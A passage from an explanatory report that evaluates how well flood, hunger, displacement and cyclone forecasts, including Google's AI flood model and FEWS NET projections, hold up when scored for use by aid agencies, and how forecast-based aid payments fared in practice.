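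Google publishes its forecasts free on a website called Flood Hub, and agencies have already released payments on them in Nigeria.

### Predicting rivers that nobody measures

Developers tune most flood models to each river using years of measured flow. But only a few per cent of the world's river basins have gauges, and poor countries tend to have the fewest public flow records.

GloFAS, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs for the EU, uses LISFLOOD, a river model of this kind. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer ECMWF model, explains that for rivers without gauges, GloFAS uses the settings of gauged rivers with a similar climate and landscape. GloFAS has been fully operational since April 2018 and forecasts the next 30 days, according to *Towards Digital Twin in Flood Forecasting with Data Assimilation Satellite Earth Observations*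 (2025).

Google instead trained one neural network on data from 5,680 river gauges around the world. For each river, the network receives a year of daily weather, a seven-day weather forecast and a fixed description of the basin, including its size, height, soil and climate. It processes the weather one day at a time and keeps a running memory, which can come to represent conditions such as how wet the ground is. During training, an algorithm compares the network's flow estimates with measurements and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

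Once trained, the network can estimate the flow of a river that wasn't in its training data. If it has learned from many small, steep basins how quickly they respond to heavy rain, it can apply that to another such basin. It doesn't use flow measurements as an input, so it runs the same way whether or not the river has a gauge.

### The 2024 test

Nearing and colleagues divided the gauges at random into ten groups. They trained the network on nine groups, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every gauge. They also kept the test years out of the training data. This is a valid test on unseen gauges, but a fairly easy one, because a test gauge could have neighbours on the same river in the training data. The team also withheld whole continents and climate zones in other tests, but the main results come from the random split.

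Each model received an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number and is low if either is low. For example, a precision of 60 per cent and a recall of 20 per cent give an F1 of 0.30. For estimates of the current day's flow, Google's model scored higher than GloFAS at 70 per cent of gauges for two-year floods and 60 per cent for five-year floods. For ten-year floods, it scored higher at 49 per cent and tied at another 27 per cent.

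The result that drew most attention was that Google's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day. Nearing and colleagues could not compare Google's forecasts with GloFAS's forecasts, because the archive of past forecasts from the latest GloFAS version didn't cover the full year. The test therefore doesn't show how many extra days of warning Google's model gives compared with a GloFAS forecast. In other ways the comparison favoured GloFAS, whose developers had tuned it on some of the rivers and years used in the test.

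The model's scores were modest. For five-year floods, the size used in the Bangladesh plan, its average F1 ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the south-west Pacific. An F1 of 0.46 could mean that the model missed 54 per cent of floods and that 54 per cent of its alarms were false. *Using AI to expand global access to reliable flood forecasts* (Matias and Nearing, 2024), a post on Google's research blog, nevertheless described "reliable flood predictions even in regions that previously lacked data". The evidence supported only the narrower claim that the predictions were usually better than those of GloFAS.

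### One flood and two thresholds

Nearing and colleagues calculated two flood thresholds for each gauge, one from the measured flows and one from the model's simulated flows. They counted a hit if the measured and simulated flows each crossed their own threshold within two days of each other.

Suppose a river exceeds 2,000 cubic metres a second once every ten years on average. A model follows the river's rises and falls well but usually underestimates its flow by 25 per cent, so the ten-year flood in its simulated history is 1,500. After a storm the river reaches 2,200 and the model gives 1,650. This estimate counts as a hit if each figure is compared with its own ten-year threshold, but as a miss if both must exceed the observed threshold of 2,000.

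Separate thresholds can also make a good estimate look bad. If the river reaches 1,800 and the model estimates exactly that, the river hasn't flooded, but the estimate has crossed the model's own, lower threshold. The test then records a false alarm even though the estimate was perfect. Li and colleagues use hypothetical cases like these to argue that observed thresholds give the correct answer.

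The correct answer depends on how people use the estimate. An official who knows that the town floods at 2,000 and sees an estimate of 1,650 will probably do nothing, and the town will flood without warning. But a plan that releases cash when the model's estimate passes 1,500 will correctly pay out.

### Two days or the same day

Suppose the river crosses its threshold on Wednesday and the model crosses its own on Friday. With a tolerance of two days, this counts as a hit. If the days must match, it counts as two errors: a missed flood on Wednesday, which lowers recall, and a false alarm on Friday, which lowers precision.

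Li and colleagues found that this change alone cut the model's median F1 for five-year floods from about 0.42 to under 0.20. At a typical gauge, then, roughly half of the original hits, or somewhat more, were a day or two out. (Matias and Nearing's blog post gives the tolerance as one day, though the *Nature* paper says two.)

Li and colleagues object that an estimate of today's flow is useless for preparation if the flood came two days ago. This is true of a nowcast but less true of a forecast. If an agency is warned of a flood seven days ahead and it arrives two days early, the agency still has five days to act. The two-day tolerance also covers floods that arrive later than predicted, which give the agency extra time.

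A same-day rule also has technical problems. Taccari and colleagues point out that gauges record flow by the local day while the weather data follow Universal Time, so rain can appear on the day before or after the rise it caused. The rule also penalises forecasts for large, slow rivers the most. If a river's flow is rising by 3 per cent a day as it nears the threshold, a model that underestimates the flow by 6 per cent will predict the crossing about two days late. The rule counts this as a missed flood, though few people would if the river stayed in flood for weeks.

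### What the re-analysis found

Li and colleagues used Google's published estimates for 5,065 gauges and changed the scoring code. Only about 260 of those gauges had recorded a 100-year flood, so for the rarer floods they pooled the events from all gauges before calculating the scores. These are their results for the current day's flow:

| Size of flood | Precision, original rules | Precision, observed threshold and same day | Recall, original rules | Recall, observed threshold and same day |
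|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 32% | 7% | 34% | 6% |
| 50-year | 21% | 2% | 21% | 5% |
| 100-year | 17% | 1% | 14% | 6% |

The choice of rules could determine whether an agency should use the model. In the earlier example, 50 dollars of aid prevented 200 dollars of losses, so a trigger needed a precision above 25 per cent. For ten-year floods, the model exceeds that threshold under the original rules, but its precision is only 7 per cent under the strict ones. At that level, aid would have to prevent losses worth about 14 times its cost to break even. These precision figures are worldwide averages, and an agency needs the figure for its own river.

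Li and colleagues describe the model as having "alarmingly high (>90%) rates of false positives". In statistics, a false positive rate normally means the share of days without a flood on which an alarm sounds. Their figure is the share of alarms that were false, which is 100 per cent minus the precision. The two figures differ greatly when floods are rare. Suppose 1,000 years of gauge records contain 100 ten-year floods. With the strict scores, the model would catch 6 of them and raise about 80 false alarms. About 93 per cent of its alarms would be false, but it would raise a false alarm on only about 0.02 per cent of days without a flood. People beside any one gauge would have good reason to distrust an alarm, but they would get one only about every 12 years.

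Dividing recall by precision gives the number of alarms for each real flood. Under the original rules this ratio is close to one for all three flood sizes, as expected when the model's threshold comes from its own history. Under the strict rules it is still about one for ten-year floods but rises to about six for 100-year floods, although rounding makes that figure very approximate. The model's predictions are probably too high on some rivers, so that they repeatedly exceed the observed 100-year level during fairly ordinary floods. If so, part of the 1 per cent precision reflects a constant error that a forecaster could correct.

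Correcting it would still leave the claim about extreme floods unsupported. Even with separate thresholds and two days of tolerance, 83 per cent of the alarms for 100-year floods were false and the model missed 86 per cent of those floods. The *Nature* paper has "extreme floods" in its title but gives no scores for floods rarer than ten-year ones, and Li and colleagues argue that ten-year floods are hardly extreme. The thresholds for 100-year floods are also uncertain, because the original dataset has an average of about 27 years of records per river and a 100-year level must be mostly extrapolated from smaller floods.

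GloFAS also did worse under the stricter rules, and Google's model still outperformed it whether Li and colleagues used separate or observed thresholds. Li and colleagues argue, however, that beating a weak competitor doesn't make a model ready for use, and that national agencies often have models that are tuned to local rivers and outperform GloFAS. This objection is fair where such models exist, but many of the places that depend on GloFAS don't have them.

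The re-analysis covers only nowcasts, but anticipatory action needs forecasts, which would normally score lower under the same rules. Accuracy can fall quickly as forecasts look further ahead. Taccari and colleagues tested ECMWF's new model, without changing it, on weather forecasts made further and further ahead. Beyond five days, at a typical gauge, it did worse than predicting the river's average flow every day. Almost all of the loss came from errors in timing, since the average and variability of the predicted flow stayed about right.

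### The case for separate thresholds

A model that always runs 25 per cent low is easy to use once people know about the error, and comparing its estimates with its own history corrects for it automatically. This method also works on rivers without gauges, where nobody can calculate a threshold from observations. Taccari and colleagues use separate thresholds for the same reasons, but their support isn't independent, because two of them also co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

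They combined separate thresholds with a same-day rule and reported that ECMWF's model had a precision of at least 85 per cent for floods up to the five-year size and no false alarms for rarer floods. A same-day rule therefore doesn't necessarily reduce precision to a few per cent. But ECMWF's model tends to underestimate peaks and rarely raises an alarm, so its precision could be high even if it missed most floods. It also had an easier task than Google's model because it had been trained on earlier years of data from the same gauges.

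Separate thresholds work only if the model's error is steady. If a model runs 25 per cent low in ordinary floods and 50 per cent low in the worst ones, a threshold based on its own history won't fully correct the error. Li and colleagues accept that separate thresholds can be legitimate for some purposes, but argue that anyone who wants to trust a model on rivers without gauges must first show that it matches measured floods on rivers that have them. An earlier conference abstract by much the same team, *Importance of scientific rigour in validating machine learning models* (Razavi, Li and colleagues, 2025), was harsher, accusing the *Nature* paper of "multiple critical flaws" that inflated its results.

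Google's researchers gave feedback on a draft of the re-analysis but do not appear to have published a reply. The *Nature* paper addresses one possible misreading by stressing that it compared every model with measured flows. Separate thresholds changed what counted as a flood in the model's output, but the model still had to match floods in the measured flows.

The critics are right that the original scores hide errors in the predicted size and timing of floods, and that Google should have shown how much its results depended on the scoring rules. But the critics' own rules are too strict to measure usefulness in general, especially for aid that agencies send several days before a flood.

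### Version 2

Google has since replaced the model. In *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*, Cohen (2024) announced a version trained on nearly 16,000 gauges, with additional weather forecasts from GraphCast, an AI model built by Google DeepMind. The new model's forecasts seven days ahead were about as accurate as the old model's at five days.

*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, an April 2026 preprint by Cohen, Amira and colleagues, reports that version 2 extends the reliable forecast by six days on rivers with gauges in the training data and by one day on rivers without. These figures compare the new model's forecasts with the old model's nowcast. On gauged rivers, the new six-day forecast was not significantly worse than the old estimate of the current day. A June 2026 blog post by Nearing and Cohen, *The next chapter in flood resilience*,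 described the gain as "relative to the previous version", which a reader could easily take to mean six more days of warning. Two days is the better estimate of what a user gained by switching from the old version's forecasts to the new one's.

The results without local gauge data are usually the relevant ones for aid agencies. Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect match with the measured flow and 0 for a forecast no better than the river's average. Seven days ahead, version 2 had a median score of 0.64 on gauged rivers and 0.48 on ungauged ones. Version 1 scored 0.37 on ungauged rivers, as did version 2 without GraphCast, so the improvement there came from better weather forecasts and not from the new network or the extra gauges.

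None of these scores measures how well the model predicts individual floods. In public reviews of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026), Dai Yamazaki and Wenzhong Li objected that the preprint presents a flood forecasting system without measuring how well it predicts flood peaks. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, hydrologists at BOKU University in Vienna, made the same point in a comment and noted that the 2024 paper had at least scored forecasts of flood events.

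Suppose the invented river's average flow is 400 cubic metres a second, and a new model gets the timing of every rise and fall right but makes each departure from the average 20 per cent too small. The model's Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency is 0.96, which is nearly perfect. But when the river reaches 2,200, the model gives 1,840, below the observed threshold of 2,000. It would miss every flood that peaked below 2,400.

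Separate thresholds would solve the problem if the model lowered peaks equally at every lead time. However, Cohen and colleagues found that GraphCast reduces the variability of the forecasts, and they note that AI weather forecasts tend to smooth out extremes more at longer lead times. A trigger based on the model's same-day estimates could then be too high for its seven-day forecasts, and floods would occur without triggering payments. The reviewers suspected that this smoothing made peaks too low, but nobody has published the size of the effect.

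Because version 2 trained on many more gauges, Yamazaki also asked whether some rivers had moved from the ungauged group to the gauged group between versions. If they had, part of the six-day gain would come from having local records. The gain would still help people on those rivers, but it wouldn't mean the model had improved elsewhere.

Where there is no gauge, Google checks whether satellite radar images show flooding when its model gives a flow above the ten-year level. The satellite passed over only every 12 days, so it missed many floods. Google therefore also accepts some places because a similar place nearby passed a check. Flood Hub's layer for experts includes "virtual gauges" whose forecasts Google couldn't check or that didn't score well enough. An agency should find out whether its river has one of these gauges before writing a trigger.

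### Matching the test to the decision

An agency that wants to use any of these models needs a test that follows its own plan:

| Decision | Flood threshold for the test | Timing tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Send cash to a district several days ahead | The model's own, calculated at the lead time in the plan | Up to the days that the agency can spare |
| Evacuate a town that floods at a known level | Observed | Same day, or hours on a fast river |
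| Choose between two models | The kind that the plan will use, for both models | The same for both |
| Act on a river without a gauge | The model's own, checked against satellite images or damage records | As wide as the gaps in those records require |

Cash aid can tolerate a timing error equal to the forecast's lead time minus the time needed to pay. If an agency needs three days to pay and uses a seven-day forecast, the flood can arrive up to four days earlier than predicted and the money will still get there first. With a four-day forecast, the margin is one day. The Bangladesh trigger allows for some error in timing because it is based on high flow over a three-day period.

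Evacuation is different because people need to know how high the water will rise and when. A model that ranks floods correctly but underestimates their flow by 25 per cent could lead officials to leave people in houses that will flood, unless somebody corrects the figure. The observed threshold and the same-day rule are reasonable for evacuation, although a worldwide model that updates once a day is probably unsuitable for a fast river.

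Neither side of the dispute tested the probabilities that a cost-loss calculation requires. Google's model predicts a range of possible flows and gives each a probability, but the 2024 study scored only the median and the version 2 preprint scored only the average.

*Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub* (Kuipers, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in Mali that was much closer to the decision an aid agency faces. It used past forecasts at several lead times to compare GloFAS and Google's model with the country's existing trigger model, and checked the resulting triggers by administrative area against river measurements and records of flood damage. GloFAS and Google's model performed about equally well in areas that flood often, and the results suggested that Mali could extend its warnings beyond the current four days. The damage records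 were the weakest evidence. They came from disaster databases, government records and newspaper reports, so a correct forecast in a remote district would count as a false alarm if nobody recorded the flood.

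## Forecasts issued during crises and scored afterwards

In a back-test, researchers already know what happened when they choose the test years, the definition of a hit and the version of the model to publish. If a team tries 20 models with no skill, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one looks good is 64 per cent. A forecast published before the event is stronger evidence, because nobody could have tuned it to the outcome.

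A live forecast has to use whatever data exists on the day it is issued, while a back-test usually uses figures that were corrected later. In a crisis, price reports arrive late, clinics stop reporting and statistical offices correct their first figures months afterwards.

Records of live forecasts build up slowly, and someone has to decide what happened before a forecast can be scored. Hunger forecasts are also hard to score because a good warning may bring aid that prevents the predicted hunger, making the forecast look wrong.

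### Hunger projections and what followed

FEWS NET has one of the longest records of live forecasts. It publishes maps of the current phase in each area and projections for the following months, three times a year since 2016. Analysts start from current conditions, make assumptions about rain, prices, fighting and aid, and work out the most likely result. FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* describes this as, at its core, an "if-then" statement. Each projection is a single phase with no probability, so an auditor can check it against the phase FEWS NET later assigned to the same period.

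Several teams have scored food security forecasts issued during crises. *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) covered the longest period. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2024) used more recent reports and added simple baselines. *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva, 2020) looked at the Horn of Africa and nearby countries, and *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) compared FEWS NET with the IPC in Somalia.

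| Audit | Places and period | Projections that matched the later phase | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backer and Billing | 25 African countries, 2009–2020 | 84% | Too severe |
| Bertetti and colleagues | 24 African countries and Yemen, from 2016 | 78% | Varied |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Six countries in and around the Horn, 2011–2019 | From 80% in South Sudan to 95% in Uganda | Too mild, after an adjustment for aid |
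| Seyffer and colleagues, FEWS NET | Somalia, 2017–2025 | 62% | Too severe |
| Seyffer and colleagues, IPC | Somalia, 2017–2025 | 65% | Too severe |

The overall figures overstate forecasting skill because many areas rarely change phase. Uganda is food secure most of the time, so a projection of phase 1 there is usually right. Bertetti and colleagues found that repeating the last known phase, a method called persistence, was right 76 per cent of the time, only two percentage points less than FEWS NET. Repeating the phase from the same season a year earlier was right 67 per cent of the time.

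Krishnamurthy and colleagues also counted how many of the most important phase changes the analysts foresaw, which the accuracy figures don't show. Areas moved up into phase 3 or worse 3,014 times during the study, and FEWS NET had projected 1,949 of those moves, or 65 per cent. A persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would have caught none. This is good evidence that the analysts know something the last map doesn't show, and predicting such moves is the task at which machine-learning models did worst in back-tests. However, the 65 per cent figure measures recall, so it doesn't account for false alarms. Analysts were also better at foreseeing crises in places where crises were common. In northern South Sudan they missed fewer than 20 per cent of the moves into crisis, while in parts of northern Somalia there was only one such move and they missed it.

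Forecasts were less accurate when conditions changed unusually. Choularton and Krishnamurthy (2019) found in *How accurate is food security early warning?* that accuracy in Ethiopia dropped significantly during the El Niño of 2015–16. In Somalia in late 2019, after a long drought, far more rain fell than analysts had expected, and floods drove people from their homes. Bertetti and colleagues found that the worst round of projections came in mid-2020, when analysts overestimated how quickly COVID-19 would make people hungry and projected emergencies in Yemen and Sudan that did not occur. Projections for South Sudan were right only 60 per cent of the time, mostly because fighting broke out with little warning. Across the Horn of Africa, though, Krishnamurthy and colleagues judged uncertain weather forecasts twice as important a source of error as conflict.

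Accuracy also falls as hunger gets worse. According to *Five levels of famine prevention*, the 84 per cent accuracy that Backer and Billing found overall fell to 29 per cent for projections of famine. In Somalia, both FEWS NET and the IPC were right less than half the time when they projected phase 3 or 4. Of all FEWS NET's projections there, 27 per cent were too severe and 12 per cent too mild. For the IPC, the figures were 22 and 14 per cent. The largest errors came near the end of the 2017 and 2021–23 droughts or just after, when analysts expected hunger to last longer than it did.

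The IPC's slightly better score in Somalia doesn't show that its analysts are better. Most of its projections looked two to five months ahead, compared with four to eight for FEWS NET, and Seyffer and colleagues could score only 12 rounds of IPC projections. The more important difference is how often each source projected phase 4 or worse. In some central and southern districts, FEWS NET did so for 20 to 30 per cent of months and the IPC for less than 10 per cent, although their average ratings of current conditions were almost identical. A plan that pays when a district is projected to reach phase 4 would therefore pay much more often there if it used FEWS NET's projections than if it used the IPC's.

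A projection that is right less than half the time can still justify spending. If 40 per cent of phase 4 projections prove correct, an agency that acts when the probability of phase 4 is at least 25 per cent should act on them. Many of the districts where the projection was wrong will be in phase 3, where people also need help. The projections do not include a probability, but audits can provide a rough estimate if they report results separately for each phase.

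These checks are not fully independent. FEWS NET writes both the projection and the later assessment, so if analysts made the same mistake in both, the projection would still count as correct. Seyffer and colleagues accept that they measured consistency, not accuracy. IPC working groups are also reluctant to place areas just over the threshold for phase 3. If that reluctance is stronger for current assessments than for projections, some projections that looked too severe were correct.

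### Two droughts in Somalia

In August 2010, FEWS NET predicted that a developing La Niña would bring poor rains to the Horn of Africa. It later warned that herding families in south and central Somalia, where agencies expected to deliver little aid, would probably become extremely short of food, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). The first specific warning of famine came in March 2011, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). The UN declared famine that July. The well-known 11 months of warnings included about four months' notice of famine itself, still enough time to ship food.

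The famine probably killed about 258,000 people, half of them under five, according to IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017). The forecast was clearly correct, and it is easy to score partly because so little aid arrived in time to change the result.

The next major drought began in 2020. Climate models had projected wetter springs in the region, but five rainy seasons in a row failed. FEWS NET's researchers had used sea-surface temperatures to predict the dry seasons. More than 20 million people experienced extreme hunger and more than 9 million animals died, according to Eos. In September 2022, the IPC's famine review committee projected famine in parts of Somalia's Baidoa and Burhakaba districts between October and December. In December, analysts found that conditions had not reached the famine threshold and instead projected famine for April to June 2023 unless aid increased, but the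 UN never declared one.

Under strict scoring, these would count as two false alarms, but this time donors had responded. FEWS NET says its warnings helped motivate more than $1.8 billion in American aid to the region. Food prices and rainfall also improved in 2023, so aid was not the only reason the forecasts didn't come true.

Famine was not declared in Somalia in 2022, but researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and Imperial College London later estimated that the drought caused about 43,000 extra deaths there that year, perhaps half of them among young children. A district can come close to all three famine thresholds and still be classified as "no famine".

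### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The best-known example is the set of Ebola scenarios for Liberia and Sierra Leone that the CDC published in September 2014. The CDC projected that, without further intervention or changes in people's behaviour, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. If about 70 per cent of patients were in treatment units or other places where they were unlikely to infect anyone, the epidemic would be nearly over by that date. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone together reported about 28,600 cases in the entire epidemic.

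The estimate of 1.4 million Ebola cases described what would happen without further action, though many people remember it as a failed prediction. Governments sent help and people changed how they nursed the sick and buried the dead, so the small final total doesn't show whether the scenario was right or wrong. New cases in Liberia were falling by October, before most of the new treatment units had opened. People's own precautions may have caused much of the decline, or cases might never have kept doubling every 15 to 20 days, as the scenario assumed for Liberia.

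Hunger projections are less extreme, because they already include the aid that analysts expect. The FEWS NET *Food Assistance Outlook Brief* (2026) gives the phases expected in December 2026 after "planned and likely deliveries" of food. If a projection turns out to be too severe, food aid can explain the error only if more arrived than was planned. A projection will be too mild if a donor cancels deliveries that analysts were counting on.

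Povey (2026), in *5 Key Reasons FEWS NET Should Be a National and International Priority*, argues that successful aid explains the bias towards severe projections. Citing Backer and Billing, she writes that nearly 86 per cent of the phase 4 projections that drew aid ended in phase 3 and another 14 per cent in phase 2. Those figures add up to 100 per cent, so they appear to cover only the projections that turned out too severe. If so, they measure how far off those projections were, not how often projections were too severe. A district can also be in a milder phase than expected for many reasons besides aid.

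Krishnamurthy and colleagues provide better evidence by adjusting for aid. Since 2012, FEWS NET has marked areas that would be in a worse phase without aid and estimated how much worse. The researchers added that difference back before scoring the projections, and 63 per cent of the wrong projections were then too mild, the opposite of what Backer and Billing found. The two audits also cover different sets of countries and weight areas differently, and the estimates of what aid achieved are FEWS NET's own. Still, a reversal this large suggests that aid could account for a good part of the apparent bias.

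Seyffer and colleagues think aid probably had little influence in Somalia, because agencies had carried out few anticipatory programmes there. But ordinary food aid can also keep a district out of phase 4, and Somalia received a great deal of it in 2022, so looking only at anticipatory programmes seems to be the wrong test. They found that errors were largest as droughts ended, when both rain and food had arrived, so either could explain the errors.

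To tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm, analysts would need to record beforehand which phase they expect, what rain, prices, fighting and aid they assume, and which phase they would expect without the aid. Afterwards, someone would need to record the actual weather and prices, when aid reached each district, and survey data on deaths and malnutrition. The table shows how to read that record when a projected emergency did not happen.

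| Rain, prices and fighting | Aid | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | More than assumed, and in time | Aid prevented the emergency |
| As assumed | No more than assumed | Analysts misjudged how well people could cope |
| Better than assumed | No more than assumed | False alarm |
| Better than assumed | More than assumed | Unclear without similar districts that got less aid |

Somalia in 2022–23 belongs in the last row. In such cases, comparing districts that received extra food with those that did not can help. Suppose analysts project phase 4 in 100 districts and extra food reaches 50 of them. Phase 4 follows in 10 of those 50 and in 30 of the 50 that get none. The simple score is 40 per cent. If the two groups were alike to begin with, the extra food kept about 20 districts out of phase 4, and without it the projections would have been right about 60 per cent of the time.

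Agencies don't choose districts at random, though. This calculation overstates the effect of the food if they sent it to places that were easy to reach and would have done better anyway, and understates the effect if they sent it to the worst places first.

### FEWS NET after the 2025 aid cuts

A record like this depends on continued publication. In January 2025, the Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid took FEWS NET offline. It had published dozens of reports a year, but it released only one, in May, before it came back online, according to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online*. It relaunched its website in mid-2025 and promised to restore full coverage and fill the gaps in its data, according to FEWS NET (2025). The State Department was due to take over its management from USAID, the US aid agency that the administration was closing.

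Coverage has since been patchy. FEWS NET has not reported on hunger in Gaza since autumn 2025, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). Its updates on Somalia stopped in summer 2026, and an August brief on expected food needs left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen. After several organisations and former USAID staff objected, the State Department told NPR on 31 August that reporting on all three would resume in September.

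Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official who now heads Refugees International, suspects that the administration didn't want its own system to document the effects of its aid cuts. The State Department said that coverage has always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost. Either way, the gap in Somalia coverage came at a bad time, because FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026) had warned in June of possible famine if flooding was extreme. A warning like that is of little use unless someone reports whether extreme flooding has occurred.

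The IPC's *Somalia* (2026) estimated that six million Somalis were in phase 3 or worse between April and June 2026, over half a million more than the IPC had first projected. It mainly blamed poor rain and rising costs. Aid had also shrunk. Konyndyk told NPR that WFP had once used American money to help feed about two million Somalis a month, but by August it was reaching 350,000, on half rations.

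The IPC can't simply replace FEWS NET. It works through national groups that include governments, and Sudan's government stopped cooperating with it in 2024 (Michigan Public, 2025). Triggers that use FEWS NET's projections would also need adjusting. A Red Cross drought plan for Somalia, approved in 2024, pays only when both a drought forecast and FEWS NET's hunger projections pass their thresholds. With IPC projections and the same threshold, it would probably pay less often, because the IPC projects fewer emergencies.

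### Where people will flee

Forecasts of displacement have a shorter record. Aid agencies usually put an expected number of displaced people in each country's annual plan. Kjærum and Madsen (2025), in *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*, checked the forecasts in 140 of these plans and found that about 70 per cent were too low. The average error was 22 per cent.

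Some failures were much larger. In early August 2017, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, rated the risk of an emergency in Bangladesh as medium. It had little emergency stock there and a small team for 34,000 registered refugees. Three weeks later, Rohingya families began crossing from Myanmar in huge numbers.

The Danish Refugee Council, where Kjærum and Madsen work, has built two models to make more accurate forecasts. The first, Foresight, forecasts the number of displaced people in a country one to three years ahead. It uses more than 140 public indicators and averages the results of two kinds of model, one built from decision trees and one that adds up the weighted effects of the indicators. Across 214 forecasts in 26 countries, its average error was 19 per cent and its median error 11 per cent. For 123 country plans, Foresight's average error was 19 per cent and the planners' was 23 per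 cent.

That comparison probably favours the model. The planners had to make their forecasts in advance, while Kjærum and Madsen describe Foresight's results as "historical forecasts", which appears to mean that they ran the model on past years. Like the planners' forecasts, the model's tended to be too low, in 60 per cent of cases.

The second model, AHEAD, is meant to help decide where to send aid. It forecasts displacement three to four months ahead in districts of the Liptako-Gourma region, where Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger meet. Its main inputs are conflict, food insecurity, vegetation health and the share of people who are underweight, in both the district and its neighbours. Official counts of displaced people are irregular and often repeat an old number, so the model estimates the missing months and allows for the chance that a reported figure is out of date.

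Kjærum and Madsen tested AHEAD on 45 provinces of Burkina Faso at seven past dates, each time training it only on earlier data. AHEAD's average error was 15 per cent. Assuming that displacement would not change gave an error of 21 per cent, as did assuming that it would keep growing at its average rate over the previous two years. This is a worthwhile improvement on sensible baselines, but it comes from a back-test, and the 315 forecasts amount to far fewer independent results because they cover only seven dates in one country.

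The model was least accurate when violence suddenly drove people out. In the quarter of cases where displacement grew fastest, by more than 35 per cent, the average error was 34 per cent. Early help would matter most in these cases. The model can learn that more people will probably flee a district with frequent attacks, but when an armed group attacks a quiet district, it has little data from which to predict displacement.

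An agency also needs to know how well the model would work as a trigger. With a threshold of 1,200 newly displaced people, AHEAD was right 69 per cent of the time, with 17 per cent misses and 14 per cent false alarms. With a threshold of 10,000, it raised an alarm 12 per cent of the time and was right 90 per cent of the time, but judging that result would require separate counts of misses and false alarms. If all the errors were false alarms, such large movements happened in only 2 per cent of cases, and an agency that never acted would have been right more often, 98 per cent of the time. If all the errors were misses, such movements happened in 22 per cent of cases, every alarm was correct, and the model would have been a good trigger.

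Local reports may give earlier signs of sudden violence. In interviews from the Sahel, people's fear of moving around outside their town or village was a good indicator of future conflict. Kjærum and Madsen calculate that this indicator would have classified about 80 per cent of cases correctly, based on 246 combinations of place and week. As with AHEAD, how impressive that figure is depends on the share of cases with no conflict.

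UNHCR's Project Jetson, an experiment that began in 2017, used data on violence, weather and market prices to predict, a month or more ahead, how many displaced people would arrive in each region of Somalia. One input, the price of goats, came from refugees. They told the team that families sell their goats before a long journey because the animals wouldn't survive it, so a fall in prices could be an early sign that people were about to leave.

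### Cyclones

Tropical cyclone forecasts are much easier to score, because aid doesn't affect a storm's path and the path is known within days. After each season, the US National Hurricane Center compares its own forecasts and those of the main models with its record of the storms' tracks, which it first corrects using all the data that came in late.

AI models have now been tested this way. In June 2025, Google DeepMind began publishing live forecasts from an experimental cyclone model on its Weather Lab website. In Google's own back-test on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were on average 140 kilometres closer to the truth than those of the leading European system. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, made a preliminary outside analysis of the 2025 Atlantic season. He found that the model's average error at five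 days was 165 nautical miles (about 305 kilometres), compared with 360 nautical miles (about 665 kilometres) for the GFS, the main US weather model.

The GFS had a poor season, so it was a fairly weak baseline. The season also had only 13 named storms, and forecasts made a few hours apart for the same storm tend to share errors. The 2026 season, which ended on 30 November, will add a second year once the Hurricane Center finishes scoring it. Two seasons are still a short record, but each includes many forecasts that anyone can check.

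Even with a good track forecast, an agency doesn't know how many people will need help. A five-day forecast that is off by 305 kilometres can put the landfall in the wrong country, and the damage also depends on the storm's strength, rain and surge, and on how houses are built.

### General-purpose AI models

Agencies may soon ask a chatbot-style model for a forecast instead of building a specialized one. Back-tests are especially unreliable for these models, because their training data may include news reports of the event they are supposed to predict. ForecastBench, a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this problem by regularly asking AI models new questions about the future and scoring them as the answers come in. Some of its questions use the ACLED conflict database, for example whether a country will have more battles over a 30-day period than its recent average.

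In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 across all topics, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. Much stronger models have come out since then, so this gap is a poor guide to how well current models forecast.

The combined score also covers subjects such as share prices, and forecasting a national count of battles is different from forecasting how many people will flee a particular district. A closer test would be to have the models estimate the probability that each district will be in phase 3 or worse at FEWS NET's next assessment, publish the estimates in advance, and compare them with persistence and with the analysts' projections.

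## What happened when forecasts controlled the money

Aid released by a forecast can fail even when the forecast is right. Staff have to enrol people beforehand, the payments have to go through in time, and the trigger has to measure something close to the harm. Plans in Nigeria, Kenya and Malawi went wrong at different points in this process. Malawi's plan relied on a model of the season that had just ended, which isn't strictly a forecast, but a numerical threshold also controlled its payout.

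### Kogi: cash before and after the peak

GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty, first tried to get money to flood-prone households in Nigeria's Kogi State in 2022. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) reports that too few people had enrolled and that the charity was set up to pay only after major flooding had hit, so a perfect forecast would have made no difference.

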